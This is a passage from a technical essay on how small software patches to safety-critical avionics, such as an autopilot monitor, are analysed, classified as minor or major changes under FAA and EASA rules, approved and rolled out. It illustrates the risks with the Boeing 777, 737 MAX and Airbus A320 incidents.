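The turbulence patch would therefore still need its 4.6 milliseconds measured again. Scott and colleagues are still working on how to present the proofs so that human auditors will accept them. An applicant using such a proof for a Level A monitor would have to agree with the authority on which objectives the proof satisfies, and meet the rest by testing.

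### Evidence on costs and savings

Little data has been published on the cost of verifying a patch again. *Software is infrastructure* quotes the most relevant figure, an estimate by the aircraft manufacturer Dassault that formal verification saves about a person-month per flight software release, because engineers have to repeat the robustness checks each time. With two releases a year, that would add up to 20 person-months over ten years. Airbus has not published any financial estimate for unit proof. The same paper cites industry surveys with typical savings of 30–50%, but these concern formal verification in general and are of little use for estimating the savings on a small patch.

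Costs per line of code are not much help either. *ESBMC* gives about $100 per line for Level A software, and more than $25 million for a complex system. At $100 per line, a 500-line monitor would cost $50,000, which may be roughly right. But a one-line change would cost $100, which is far too low, because reading the problem report alone might cost that much.

At the other extreme, GE (2022) claimed that recertifying modest code changes can take a year and cost $5 million, which would pay for 50,000 new lines at the *ESBMC* rate. The claim comes from a press release about a $10.5 million project for DARPA, the US defence research agency, to automate certification. GE gave no data to support it and was describing aerospace platforms with tens of millions of lines of code, so the figure is a poor basis for budgeting a monitor patch.

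These costs may be so high partly because they depend on the size of the system rather than the size of the change. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues (2007), who represented a group of British avionics companies, took this view in *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification*. They reported, from analysis within the companies, that for many changes recertification costs as much as the original certification or more, but they did not publish the figures.

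Their remedy was to divide the safety case into modules. Each module records what a component guarantees and what it depends on. For example, the monitor's module might guarantee a disconnection within 0.4 seconds, provided that the autopilot's command arrives on time. The pilots' alert depends on that guarantee. If a patch keeps the guarantee, the engineers can leave the alert's safety argument unchanged. If the patch raises the delay to 0.5 seconds, they know which argument to revisit. Separate contracts link the modules, so a new argument inside one module does not require edits to the others.

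Fenn and colleagues tried a modular safety case on the mission computer of a military aircraft, alongside its conventional safety case, and concluded that it was feasible. But the trial did not cover incremental certification, the stage at which engineers would reuse modules after a change, because the process for it was still under development. The trial therefore did not demonstrate the expected savings. The companies also warned that for a small system, the extra work of dividing the safety case might outweigh the benefits. A monitor of a few hundred lines could well be too small to divide on its own, although separating it from a large autopilot might be worthwhile.

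Lower costs could also improve safety if they let manufacturers release corrections sooner. A manufacturer that saves up patches to spread the cost across them leaves known faults in service for longer. *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases*, by Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat, describes the aim of the modular process as making small, regular changes instead of occasional major updates.

In integrated modular avionics, incremental certification reduced the unit of approval from a whole computer module to one partition. *Reducing Certification Granularity to Increase Adaptability of Avionics Software* (2013) proposes certifying even smaller units, parts of an application, so that a manufacturer can adapt one part for a customer without recertifying the rest. The paper claims that this reduces costs, but its conclusion gives no figure.

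DARPA's *Automated Rapid Certification of Software* is more pessimistic about existing methods. It says that engineers re-evaluate a component in every system that uses it and have no trustworthy way to combine separate evaluations. That claim seems too strong for civil aviation, where DO-297 lets unaffected applications keep their acceptance if the applicant meets its conditions.

Lockheed Martin already uses ArcCert, a tool from the DARPA programme. It collects evidence during development and assembles it into an assurance case, a structured argument that the software meets its requirements. Traub, who works for Lockheed Martin, reports in *Transitioning Assurance Case Technology to Production* that pilot users, some of them working to DO-178, needed less time and effort to prepare for certification. The abstract of his talk does not give the size of the reduction.

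These tools mostly help engineers produce and organise evidence. Deciding which old evidence is still valid is harder to automate. *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents* (2026) presents a method for choosing the cheapest set of evidence for a software change, but assumes that the applicable evidence is already known.

Suppose the engineers need evidence about the timing of both the disconnection and the alert. Testing the monitor and the alert component separately takes a day each, while testing them together takes a day and a half, so the combined test is the quickest way to cover both. But if someone has wrongly marked the old alert test as still valid, testing only the monitor will appear to be enough. Skipping the alert test saves half a day but lets through a fault that gives the pilots a false warning that the monitor has failed.

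*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) leaves more of this to people. Its framework attaches an estimated cost to each claim in the safety argument. After a change, engineers use automated tools to renew the evidence for low-cost claims and review complex or high-impact claims by hand. For the 0.5-second patch, a computer could repeat the disconnection tests overnight, while the safety engineers and pilots decide whether 5 degrees of extra elevator travel is acceptable.

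## Classifying the change and getting it approved

Once the engineers know what a patch affects, the manufacturer classifies it as a minor or a major change. The class determines who can approve the patch and how much the authority sees beforehand. A minor change to a Level A monitor still has to meet the Level A objectives, so classifying a patch as minor does not reduce the verification.

### The legal test

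US regulations define a minor change as one with "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else affecting airworthiness (section 21.93, *Changes to Type Certificates*, eCFR). Every other change is major. EASA applies almost the same test under point 21.A.91, but adds environmental effects and operational suitability data, which cover things such as pilot training and the equipment an aircraft may fly without.

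On a plain reading, an improvement counts as an effect too. The airlines want a delay of 0.5 seconds because it would noticeably change how often the autopilot disconnects. A manufacturer could reply that only effects on airworthiness matter. The trade association MARPA's marked-up copy of the FAA's 2009 draft circular *Determining the Classification of a Change to Type Design* supports that reading. That argument doesn't help much here, because the delay also determines how far a runaway autopilot can move the elevator.

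That draft was meant to standardise classification by rating the severity of a change's effects. MARPA, which represents makers of modification and replacement parts, complained that the draft "appeared to introduce more uncertainty", according to AIN's *FAA Rewriting AC on Type Design Changes* (2010). The FAA then began rewriting it.

The reference to operational suitability could matter for the patch that makes the monitor wait in turbulence, because the patched monitor needs the vertical-acceleration sensor. If airlines are currently allowed to fly with that sensor broken, the list of equipment that may be out of service would have to become stricter. The manufacturer would then need approval for the new list as well as the patch.

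### What follows from each class

| | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves it in the US | The manufacturer, by a method the FAA accepts | The FAA, or a designee it has authorised |
| What the FAA receives | Data may follow after approval | Data, the means of showing compliance and a signed statement, all before approval |
| Who approves it in the EU | EASA or an approved design organisation | EASA, or a design organisation with a specific privilege to do so |
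| What EASA receives | The compliance data, or access to them on request if a design organisation approved the change | A certification programme, including the proposed requirements, tests and schedule |

In the EU, anyone can apply for approval of a minor change, but only the holder of the aircraft's type certificate can apply to have a major change approved as a change to that certificate. An avionics company that wants to patch the monitor in an aircraft whose type certificate it doesn't hold therefore needs a supplemental type certificate if the change is major.

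Even for a minor change, EASA expects the applicant to show compliance for every area that the change physically alters or functionally affects, although a single document may be enough. If a patch affects the component that alerts the pilots, the evidence has to cover the alerts too.

EASA also doesn't examine everything in a major change. The applicant divides the work into groups and estimates how likely each group is to contain an unnoticed failure to comply, and how much harm that failure could do. It then proposes which groups EASA should check. For the 0.5-second patch, EASA might check the simulator results for pilots recovering from 5 degrees of extra elevator travel and leave the routine code reviews to the manufacturer.

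### Approval by the manufacturer's own staff

A European design organisation is a company that EASA has approved to design aircraft or changes to them. Its privileges can include classifying changes and approving minor ones and certain major ones. EASA supervises the organisation partly by inspecting its records, so it may not look at a minor patch until long after the patch has entered service, if at all.

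The FAA delegates authority to individual engineers and companies. Under its withdrawn software order, a manufacturer could agree on a procedure for classifying changes with the FAA, which then mostly checked the procedure and criteria instead of each minor change. Equipment containing a change the manufacturer considered minor was not supposed to fly until the FAA or an authorised designee agreed.

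This arrangement makes sense when a company makes hundreds of small changes a year. But classifying its own patch as minor saves the company time and money, and may also let it approve the patch itself. Under EASA's guidance, the applicant should record the reasons for each classification and consult the agency if in doubt.

Under the FAA's old order, the manufacturer could not avoid the question by letting each airline set the monitor's delay. The order let airlines alter "user-modifiable software" within approved constraints without involving the authority again, but only if the alterations did not affect safety margins, crew workload, protection mechanisms or any software outside the modifiable part. The delay does not qualify because lengthening it reduces a safety margin.

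### Equipment with its own authorisation

The test is different for equipment that the FAA has authorised under a technical standard order. The eCFR's *§ 21.619 Design changes* lets the manufacturer make minor changes without further approval. The equipment keeps its model number, and the manufacturer sends the FAA any revised data needed. As the FAA quotes the rule, a change is major only if it requires "a substantially complete investigation" of whether the equipment still meets the standard. The manufacturer must then give the equipment a new type or model designation and apply for a new authorisation.

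The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *21.A.611 Design changes* has the same test. Under it, the manufacturer must identify a minor change by a new or amended part number, whereas the US rule permits this but does not require it.

A small patch can pass this test much more easily. If a supplier sells the autopilot and its monitor as authorised equipment, even a delay of 0.5 seconds might be minor for the equipment. But the authorisation doesn't cover installation, and the aircraft manufacturer knows that its pilots have practised recovering from only 4 degrees of extra travel. The manufacturer should therefore classify the change again for the aircraft, where it may be major even if the supplier was right to call it minor for the equipment.

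### The European and British rule for software

For software, EASA's guidance to point 21.A.91 is more specific than the legal test. The current wording is the same as in the UK CAA's *Appendix A to GM 21.A.91 Examples of Major Changes per discipline*. If a failure could be major, hazardous or catastrophic, the applicant should classify a software change as major in any of these cases:

- It changes the executable code of Level A or B software, unless it only varies a parameter within a range already verified for the previous certified version.
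- It raises software to Level A, B or C, or lowers it from one of those levels.
- It deeply changes the executable code of Level C software, for example by re-engineering it for a new processor.

The rule covers software developed to the latest edition of EASA's counterpart to AC 20-115D. Applicants with older software should follow the same principles.

Confining the patch to the monitor reduces the retesting, but it can also put the change in the part of the system where the classification rule is strictest. Editing a few lines of the Level A monitor is a major change. If the engineers instead stopped the false disconnections by smoothing the commands of the Level C autopilot, the change could well be minor, provided the aircraft handled no worse and the pilots' controls and displays stayed the same.

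On a strict reading, raising the delay to 0.4 seconds is a major change, even though it seems to fit the exception for parameters. The original engineers verified every value up to that limit, and if the delay sits in a separate data file, the patch does not change the executable code. But under the same guidance, a change to a system should be major where the failure effect is catastrophic or hazardous, and the monitor guards against a catastrophic runaway. The UK CAA's *GM 21.A.91 Classification of changes to a type certificate (TC)* similarly treats changes that affect functions with such failure effects as major.

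That reading is hard to reconcile with the exception. Levels A and B correspond to those same failure effects, so if the functional test always applied, the exception would almost never make a difference, and its drafters presumably intended it to. A manufacturer could also argue that the monitor's failure is not catastrophic by itself, because the autopilot has to run away as well, but that seems inconsistent with assigning the monitor Level A. The safest course is to ask the authorities, both of which can take responsibility for reclassifying a change as minor if the applicant justifies it.

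### How the three patches compare

The FAA's section 21.93 has no such rule about executable code. Under the FAA's withdrawn order, changes were classified case by case, based on the impact analysis. The order gave a few examples of changes that might be minor, including a change of data within a set of options already verified and approved. The table applies each approach to the three patches from the previous section.

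| Patch | EU and UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of 0.4 seconds | Meets the software exception, but the functional test may still make it major | Probably minor, unless the airlines' complaints count as in-service difficulties |
| Delay of 0.5 seconds | Major, because it changes Level A code and exceeds the verified range | Almost certainly major, because it reduces a safety margin and needs new pilot tests |
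| Turbulence condition | Major, because it changes Level A code | Almost certainly major, because the monitor may ignore a runaway in turbulence |

The two approaches mostly agree on these patches but differ more over harmless edits. Suppose the monitor stores a message for maintenance crews with the date in the wrong format. Correcting the format changes Level A executable code, so the European rule classifies the change as major. The FAA's old order, however, gave the formatting of maintenance information as an example of a potentially minor change.

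The FAA's approach is better for that patch, provided the impact analysis is right. But indirect effects are difficult to trace, and the engineer who misses one may also be the person who classifies the change as minor. For a Level A monitor, the European rule seems the better default because nobody can avoid it by overlooking an effect. It does waste some effort on date formats, and it could tempt a manufacturer to postpone small corrections.

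### When a change brings in newer requirements

Classifying the patch as major does not settle which edition of the airworthiness requirements it has to meet. That depends on the changed product rule, section 21.101 in the US and point 21.A.101 in the EU, which calls for the latest requirements unless an exception applies. The applicant can use earlier ones if:

- the authority finds that the change is not significant;
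- the change does not affect the area in question; or
- meeting the latest requirements would add nothing material to safety, or would be impractical.

The earlier requirements cannot normally be older than the ones in the type certificate. If the requirements on the date of application are inadequate for a novel or unusual feature, the authority can add special conditions.

The AIA lists the resulting classes in order of relative risk. The third column here is only an illustration.

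| Class | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Those in the type certificate | Delay of 0.4 seconds, if the authority agrees that it is minor |
| Major, not significant | Earlier requirements allowed | Delay of 0.5 seconds, or the turbulence condition |
| Major, significant | The latest, with the exceptions above | A change that does not keep the aircraft's general configuration |
| Major, substantial | A new type certificate | A redesign for which most of the old compliance evidence is no longer applicable |

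EASA automatically treats minor changes as not significant, but many major changes are not significant either. A change is major if it appreciably affects airworthiness, as a single wrong number in a monitor can. Significance depends on how far the product has moved from the one the authority originally certified, and replacing 0.3 with 0.5 leaves the aircraft's configuration and construction unchanged.

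Suppose the authority certified the aircraft to the 1998 requirements and the manufacturer applies to change the monitor in 2026. If the change is major but not significant, the manufacturer can show that the monitor meets the 1998 requirements. It still has to submit its evidence and get the major change approved.

A change is automatically significant if "the assumptions used for certification" of the product no longer hold, and the 0.5-second patch contradicts the assumption that a runaway moves the elevator no more than 4 degrees past its limit. This contradiction is probably too narrow to count, because EASA's *Annex I to ED Decision 2017/024/R* (2017) tells applicants to describe changes at a high level, such as a thrust increase or a conversion from passengers to cargo. But the authority decides whether the change is significant, so the manufacturer should raise the point early.

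Manufacturers also can't avoid a "significant" classification by splitting a large change into small ones. In EASA's example, an applicant proposing a 5% weight increase after earlier increases of 4% and 3% under the same requirements has to account for a total of about 12%. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer that raises the delay from 0.3 to 0.4 seconds and later to 0.5 should assess the second patch as an increase of 0.2 seconds.

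### Reforms since 2020

In December 2020, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Section 105 requires manufacturers of transport category airplanes, including airliners, to give the FAA "safety critical information", even where the FAA has delegated its work. This information includes the design, intended functions and failure modes of autopilots, and the safety assessments of systems whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. Manufacturers must also disclose later changes that would materially alter the information.

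The FAA's draft policy, *Classification of Type Design Changes That Would Materially Alter Safety Critical Information*, would make all such changes major. Companies with delegated powers would have six months to update their procedures. The draft covers changes to an analysis as well as to a design, so a manufacturer that revised its safety assessment to accept 5 degrees of elevator travel could not treat the revision as minor. The 0.4-second patch is less clear. It might be a material alteration if the manufacturer had told the FAA that the delay was 0.3 seconds, but perhaps not if it had disclosed the whole verified range. For autopilot monitors, the policy would bring the US closer to the European result.

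The FAA's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*, a rule proposed in 2024, would write the disclosure duties into the certification regulations.

Reform of the changed product rule has been slower. Section 117 of the Act required an international team to study the rule. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022) gives the recommendations of that team, whose members came from the aviation authorities of the US, the EU, Canada, Brazil, China and Japan. Congress addressed the rule again in the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 (EPA, 2024). An advisory committee then delivered the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024), which covers objective criteria for substantial changes.

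According to Broderick's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*, the FAA aimed to update the rule by the end of 2025. But in August 2026, section 21.101 still had the text of its February 2024 amendment. The committee was still working that summer, and it recommended new examples for the guidance on classifying changes in an addendum published by the FAA (2026). In Europe, EASA has proposed, in a document held by the Estonian transport authority, Transpordiamet, adding the international team's recommendations on point 21.A.101.

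Another US proposal could change the "latest requirements". In June 2026 the FAA proposed to modernise its certification standards for transport airplanes and their engines, partly to reduce special conditions and exemptions. The DOT, the FAA's parent department, later announced a longer comment period. A monitor patch that is not significant could still be approved under the older requirements.

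### Releasing the patch to the fleet

Approval changes the design, but each aircraft keeps the old monitor until someone replaces it. The manufacturer gives the new software its own part number and normally issues a service bulletin telling airlines how to install it. The FAA's withdrawn order listed what the installation document should contain, including which aircraft and hardware the software fits, how to check that it loaded correctly, and what to do if it didn't.

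For software that maintenance crews load on the aircraft, the procedure goes roughly like this:

1. The crew checks the part number of the installed software.
2. They load the new version on the ground, where the lock against loading in flight allows it.
3. The system checks that the file is intact. Typically, it calculates a number from the file's contents and compares it with the expected value.
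4. The crew reads the new part number electronically and confirms that the aircraft is approved to use it with the installed hardware.
5. They record the new version in the maintenance log.

If the part number or the integrity check is wrong, the aircraft should not leave unless its minimum equipment list allows the crew to disable the equipment and fly without it. The FAA also warned that the integrity check has to be strong enough for the software level. A 16-bit check misses about one random corruption in 65,000, while a 32-bit check misses about one in 4 billion. An attacker could defeat either by calculating a new check value.

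The delivery method can also affect the classification. EASA's guidance treats a new wireless link between the aircraft's control systems and a more open network as a major change if the security risks of an unsafe condition need mitigation. Delivering a minor patch over a new link could therefore require a major change.

An airline can usually decide whether and when to follow a service bulletin, unless the authority issues an airworthiness directive because the old monitor is unsafe. Under section 21.99 of the US rules, if the FAA finds that a design change is necessary, it can require the manufacturer to submit one and then make the approved data available to operators. In the EU, a change that a directive makes mandatory is normally major. EASA can agree to treat a simple change as minor because it is already involved, and a change approved as minor before EASA decided to issue the directive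 stays minor unless EASA decides to review it.

Until every airline has installed the patch, the fleet contains both versions. Pilots may fly an aircraft with a 0.3-second delay in the morning and one with a 0.5-second delay in the afternoon. Versions can also differ within one aircraft, for example if only one of its two monitors has the new delay. If either monitor can disconnect the autopilot, the old one still trips after 0.3 seconds and the airline gains nothing from the patch. If both have to agree, a runaway lasts the full 0.5 seconds. In its order, the FAA therefore asked applicants to define which versions airlines could mix on redundant equipment, and what to do if only some of the loads succeeded.

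The 0.5-second patch also needs a new version of the alert component, so installation order matters. If the maintenance crew loads only the new monitor, the pilots get the false failure reports that the new alert component was meant to prevent. If the crew loads only the new alert component, and it waits 0.55 seconds instead of 0.45, the pilots learn of a real monitor failure 0.1 seconds later than before. That is probably less harmful, but the simplest solution is for the service bulletin to require both versions before the aircraft flies again.

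## How confined changes have gone wrong in service

If engineers overlook an effect of a patch, the new software can pass its tests, gain approval and reach the whole fleet before anyone notices the error. Investigators have examined software changes behind an upset on a Boeing 777, two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX and a sudden pitch-down on an Airbus A320.

Only the 777 case involves a monitor, which checked sensors and excluded the ones that failed. The 737 MAX and A320 software moved the control surfaces itself, so those two cases are analogies, but they raise the same question of what an apparently small change can affect.

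### Boeing 777: a failed sensor back in use

On 1 August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines 777 was climbing from Perth on autopilot when its nose pitched up to about 18 degrees. The aircraft rose to about 41,000 feet while its airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The pilots' displays showed it approaching both its maximum speed and its stall speed. The pilots disconnected the autopilot, flew manually and landed safely back at Perth.

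The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) traces the upset to the air data inertial reference unit, a computer that supplies airspeed, attitude and acceleration to the flight controls and other systems. The unit had six accelerometers, some of them spares so that airlines could postpone repairs. The monitor was the fault-detection software, which checked the accelerometers and excluded any that failed.

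The failure took four years to develop:

1. In June 2001, accelerometer 5 failed and began giving false high readings. The software excluded it.
2. The unit restarted, as it did whenever the aircraft's electrical system was shut down and switched on again. A maintenance computer had recorded the failure, but the unit's software did not check that record at start-up.
3. In August 2005, accelerometer 6 failed. The software correctly excluded it, but started using accelerometer 5 again.

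The unit then sent false accelerations to the flight controls and marked them as valid.

Every version of the software up to -07 contained this error, but an earlier version had masked it.

| Version | Change | State of the error |
|---|---|---|
| -03 | – | Present, but other functions suppressed it |
| -04 (December 1998) | Revised those functions to make workshop repairs easier | Exposed |
| -07 (on this aircraft from January 2005) | Later update | Exposed |
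| -08 (November 2005) | Corrected the error | Removed |

From version -04 on, the software could reinstate a component after a brief fault if no further fault appeared. The engineers presumably assumed that a permanently failed sensor would still be excluded. They had no reason to doubt this, because nobody had discovered the original error.

The developers had worked to DO-178A, and their practices were consistent with the forthcoming DO-178B. Their tests never combined a high-reading failure, a restart and a second large failure. According to the ATSB, the test requirements did not identify those conditions.

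There are few enough of these sequences that a computer could test them all after every patch. Six accelerometers can fail in 30 ordered pairs. If each can fail with a high reading or a zero reading, and the unit either restarts between the failures or doesn't, there are 240 cases.

Service experience was a poor substitute for those tests. The unit's manufacturer found four other units in which two accelerometers had failed, and no false output had been reported from any of them. But most failed accelerometers read zero, which is much less dangerous than a false high reading. The record looked reassuring because the dangerous combination had not yet occurred.

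The upset would have been worse without a function in the 777's primary flight computer that compared the unit's accelerations with those from a backup. Analysis and tests during development had indicated that the false outputs this function guarded against could not occur, but Boeing kept it anyway. If an engineer had later proposed removing it to save processor time, the old analysis would have supported the proposal.

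On 29 August 2005, four weeks after the upset, the FAA ordered airlines to install version -03, which restored the functions that suppressed the error but did not remove the error. A paper on the event in NASA's archive is titled *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*. Version -08 then removed the error, and the manufacturer tested it by failing several components and restarting the unit.

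The operational characteristics analysis in the procedure described earlier covers data validation and fault mitigation, so it should have caught the effect of version -04. The engineers would have listed the failures that the old functions handled and tested whether the new ones handled them too. Traceability analysis probably would not have helped, since nobody could have recorded a link to an unknown error. The FAA published its list of analyses only in 2003, more than four years after version -04.

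### Boeing 737 MAX: new values in a table

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is software in the 737 MAX's flight control computer. It pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the large tail surface that the elevators are attached to. Like the autopilot monitor, MCAS acts automatically when a measurement passes a threshold, and the pilots have to cope if it acts at the wrong time.

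Boeing originally needed MCAS to give the 737 MAX acceptable handling in tight turns at high speed. A military tanker based on the Boeing 767 already used a version of it. In flight tests, Boeing found that the MAX's stall characteristics were unacceptable without further help, and extended MCAS to low speeds.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that a team from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C of its requirements. In Revision C, the lookup table that the software uses to determine its response in given conditions had only high-speed values. Revision D added low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E.

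The team's chair wrote that MCAS had evolved "from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". Much of that evolution came from new numbers in a table. Boeing made the change before the aircraft's first approval, so it was not a patch to software in service, but the completed safety assessment no longer covered the software as changed. The same would be true if someone raised the autopilot monitor's delay from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds and kept the old assessment.

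#### The assumptions Boeing kept

Boeing considered high speed the critical case and concluded that extending MCAS to low speeds did not require a new system safety assessment. It also left unchanged a separate analysis of combined failures, in which the angle-of-attack signal was lost on one side of the aircraft and false on the other. (Angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.) Boeing already rated this combination catastrophic, so adding MCAS could not make the rating worse. But the analysis did not cover the effect of a single false signal once MCAS could act on it.

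Boeing also assumed that repeated false activations were no worse than one, because the pilots would return the stabilizer to its proper position each time. But if they undo only part of each movement, the uncorrected parts add up.

Boeing also assumed that pilots would take one second to recognise an MCAS malfunction and three more to respond. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move 1.08 degrees in those four seconds, which Boeing expected the pilots to overcome. If they took eight seconds, it would move 2.16 degrees.

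The team found no studies that supported the FAA's guidance on these reaction times. The three-second figure dated from when pilots watched the autopilot constantly. Test pilots also know in advance which malfunction they will face, whereas on an airline flight a false angle-of-attack signal can set off other alarms that distract the crew from the moving stabilizer. Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond to such a signal came from earlier aircraft, and the company had not formally validated them for an aircraft with MCAS.

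The numerical assessment also depended on flight conditions. The probability of a false activation that Boeing classed as hazardous had to be at most 10⁻⁷. Boeing multiplied the probability of a system failure by 10⁻³, the probability that the aircraft was in the relevant part of its flight envelope (the range of speeds and manoeuvres it can fly). A system failure probability of 10⁻⁴ would therefore have been enough to meet the limit. The team objected that the 10⁻³ figure was meant for choosing flight tests.

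A factor like this can become wrong if a patch lets a function act in new conditions. If a false activation became dangerous throughout the flight, the factor would be 1. The same failure probability of 10⁻⁴ would then be 1,000 times the limit, even though the sensor and computer were as reliable as before.

#### What happened and what the FAA reviewed

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people (Roll Call, *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification*, 2019). Investigators suspected that readings from a single faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down (DW, *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*).

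After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual, including instructions for stopping a runaway stabilizer. This left the pilots as the main protection against a false activation. The FAA prohibited 737 MAX flights in the United States three days after the Ethiopian crash.

Boeing could not fix the problem by returning to Revision C, because the low-speed values were there to correct unacceptable stall characteristics. It had to repair the software, and the FAA had to review more than the lookup table. In its summary of that review, the FAA (2021) lists reliance on a single angle-of-attack sensor as the first safety issue and repeated commands after MCAS reset as the second. It also responds to recommendations from the US accident investigators, the joint review, the final Lion Air report and a special committee of the Department of Transportation.

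Boeing did not reassess system safety after the requirements changed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing should have followed the guidance on modifications in ARP4754A, the previous edition of the current aircraft development guideline. Boeing also reused parts of the previous 737's safety assessment without evaluating them sufficiently. Testing pilot workload with MCAS active and a false angle-of-attack signal might have exposed the problem before certification.

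The FAA was in a poor position to notice the omission. Several documents submitted for certification did not describe the extension of MCAS to low speeds, and the FAA had delegated approval of MCAS safety documents to Boeing. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 24 engineers, while Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 staff. The joint review team believed that greater FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

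The team also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule. The process worked for discrete changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects or how they interacted across the aircraft. A manufacturer could therefore comply with the rule for each of several small patches and still need a new assessment of the whole function.

### Airbus A320: returning to the previous version

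On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising in smooth air at 35,000 feet when its nose dropped without a command. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigator BEA, says the drop lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to a copy of the US investigators' preliminary report on the independent site NTSB Reports (2025). The pilots diverted to Tampa.

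The BEA thought the incident had probably occurred while control was switching between two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which command the surfaces that control pitch and roll. According to JetBlue's report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, the airline identified ELAC 2 as the cause and replaced it, and the system then passed its test with no further faults.

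The suspect software was a recent version called L104. It was meant to help protect the aircraft against loss of control in flight, according to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*. Airbus evidently expected the update to add protection without making the computer more vulnerable to corrupted data.

#### The emergency directive

On 28 November, Airbus told airlines to replace L104, and EASA and the FAA made this mandatory the same day. EASA's *AD No. 2025-0268-E* (2025) named the previous version, L103+, as the acceptable replacement. Airlines had to install it before an affected aircraft's next flight, but they could make up to three flights without passengers to get the aircraft to a place where they could do the work.

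The issue was urgent because a larger uncommanded elevator movement could, in the worst case, exceed the aircraft's structural capability, according to EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive in July 2026.

About 6,000 aircraft, roughly half of the A320-family fleet, needed the fix. *Airbus Warns A320 Fleet Needs Software Fix After Incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) reported that most could receive a quick software update, but about 1,000 older aircraft could not. For the newer aircraft, the update took a few hours at most and could be done between flights, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). The outlet understood that older aircraft needed new hardware. Airbus soon said the work was almost complete, according to The Nation's *Airbus Confirms A320 Fleet Fix Near Completion After Global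 Safety Scare*.

Airbus could restore the fleet this quickly because L103+ was already approved and most of the computers could load it. As with the 777, the order to revert came about four weeks after the incident. The A320s also lost whatever protection L104 had added. A manufacturer that patches the autopilot monitor should therefore keep the old version ready to install and work out beforehand which risks would return with it, in this case the false disconnections.

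Returning to old software can also mean changing documents. The July directive gave airlines seven days from its effective date to amend the affected aircraft's flight manuals. It also allowed them to replace L103+ with later versions that Airbus had approved.

#### What is known about the cause

Airbus initially warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. But *Single Event Upset*, a page from the Belgian solar research centre SIDC, reports that no solar proton event occurred in late October. Experts therefore suspected a cosmic ray, a high-energy particle from outside the solar system. Particles from either source can flip a bit in a computer's memory.

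The effect of a flipped bit depends on which number it changes. Suppose the autopilot monitor counts to 180 before disconnecting the autopilot, and a particle flips the highest of the counter's eight bits when the count is 179. The count drops to 51, which adds 128 steps. At 600 steps a second, the autopilot disconnects 0.21 seconds late, and a runaway elevator moving at 10 degrees per second travels another 2.1 degrees.

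*Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes how the software for the Airbus A380's landing gear protected against corrupted values. It stored three copies of each critical value, one of them with every bit inverted. If one copy changed, the software could detect this and restore the value from the other two. The main protection, though, came from several independent channels.

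Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, guesses that L104 added a function that other channels did not cross-check and that its software had too little protection of its own. Thales, which makes the ELAC, said that the function in question used software that Thales was not responsible for (Hepher, 2025, *Airbus A320 repairs must be before next flight, bulletin shows*).

In July 2026, EASA still described the ELAC malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor", and the US investigation was still open in August. So it is too early to name the missed step with confidence.

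If Daniels is right, the impact analysis should have covered how the new function's data would survive a bit flip. The FAA's best-practice list includes the question of whether the processor and other hardware have changed. An engineer could truthfully answer no and still overlook that the new software relied on the same memory in a more dangerous way. The data flow analysis should have identified the new critical values, and the engineers could then have tested the system by flipping bits in them. EASA had published guidance on radiation effects in 2018, so the hazard was well known.

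### How often software changes cause incidents

These cases illustrate how a change can cause harm, but they cannot be used to estimate how often, because they were chosen for having gone wrong and exclude the patches that worked. Three failures among 300 patches would be a rate of 1%, while three among 30,000 would be 0.01%. The earlier illustration assumed a 1% chance that a patch introduces a fault, which could be too high or too low.

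The ATSB quotes a Boeing magazine article that reported more than 300 accidents and incidents caused by erroneous flight-deck information between 1988 and 1999. That total includes hardware problems such as blocked airspeed tubes and doesn't separate out software changes, so it can't be used to work out how often patches cause accidents or incidents.

A useful rate would need the number of changes released, the flight hours on each version and a consistent definition of an incident. The definition matters because a count of software faults would include some that a count of unsafe conditions would leave out. For example, the 737 MAX's flight management software had a vertical navigation glitch that could appear when pilots abandoned a landing. In October 2026 the FAA concluded that the glitch was not a safety risk, because the pilots kept full control and the indications were clear.

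Airlines' choices can distort the rate too. Ostrower (2026), in *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions*, reports that US airlines had avoided the newer software for years because of its glitches and kept a version released almost a decade earlier. A version that few airlines install can have few incidents because it rarely flies. If a fault causes an incident once in 100,000 flight hours on average, and the new version has flown 50,000 hours, there is about a 61% chance that the fault has not yet caused an incident.

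## Applying the procedure to an AI safety oracle and its audit state

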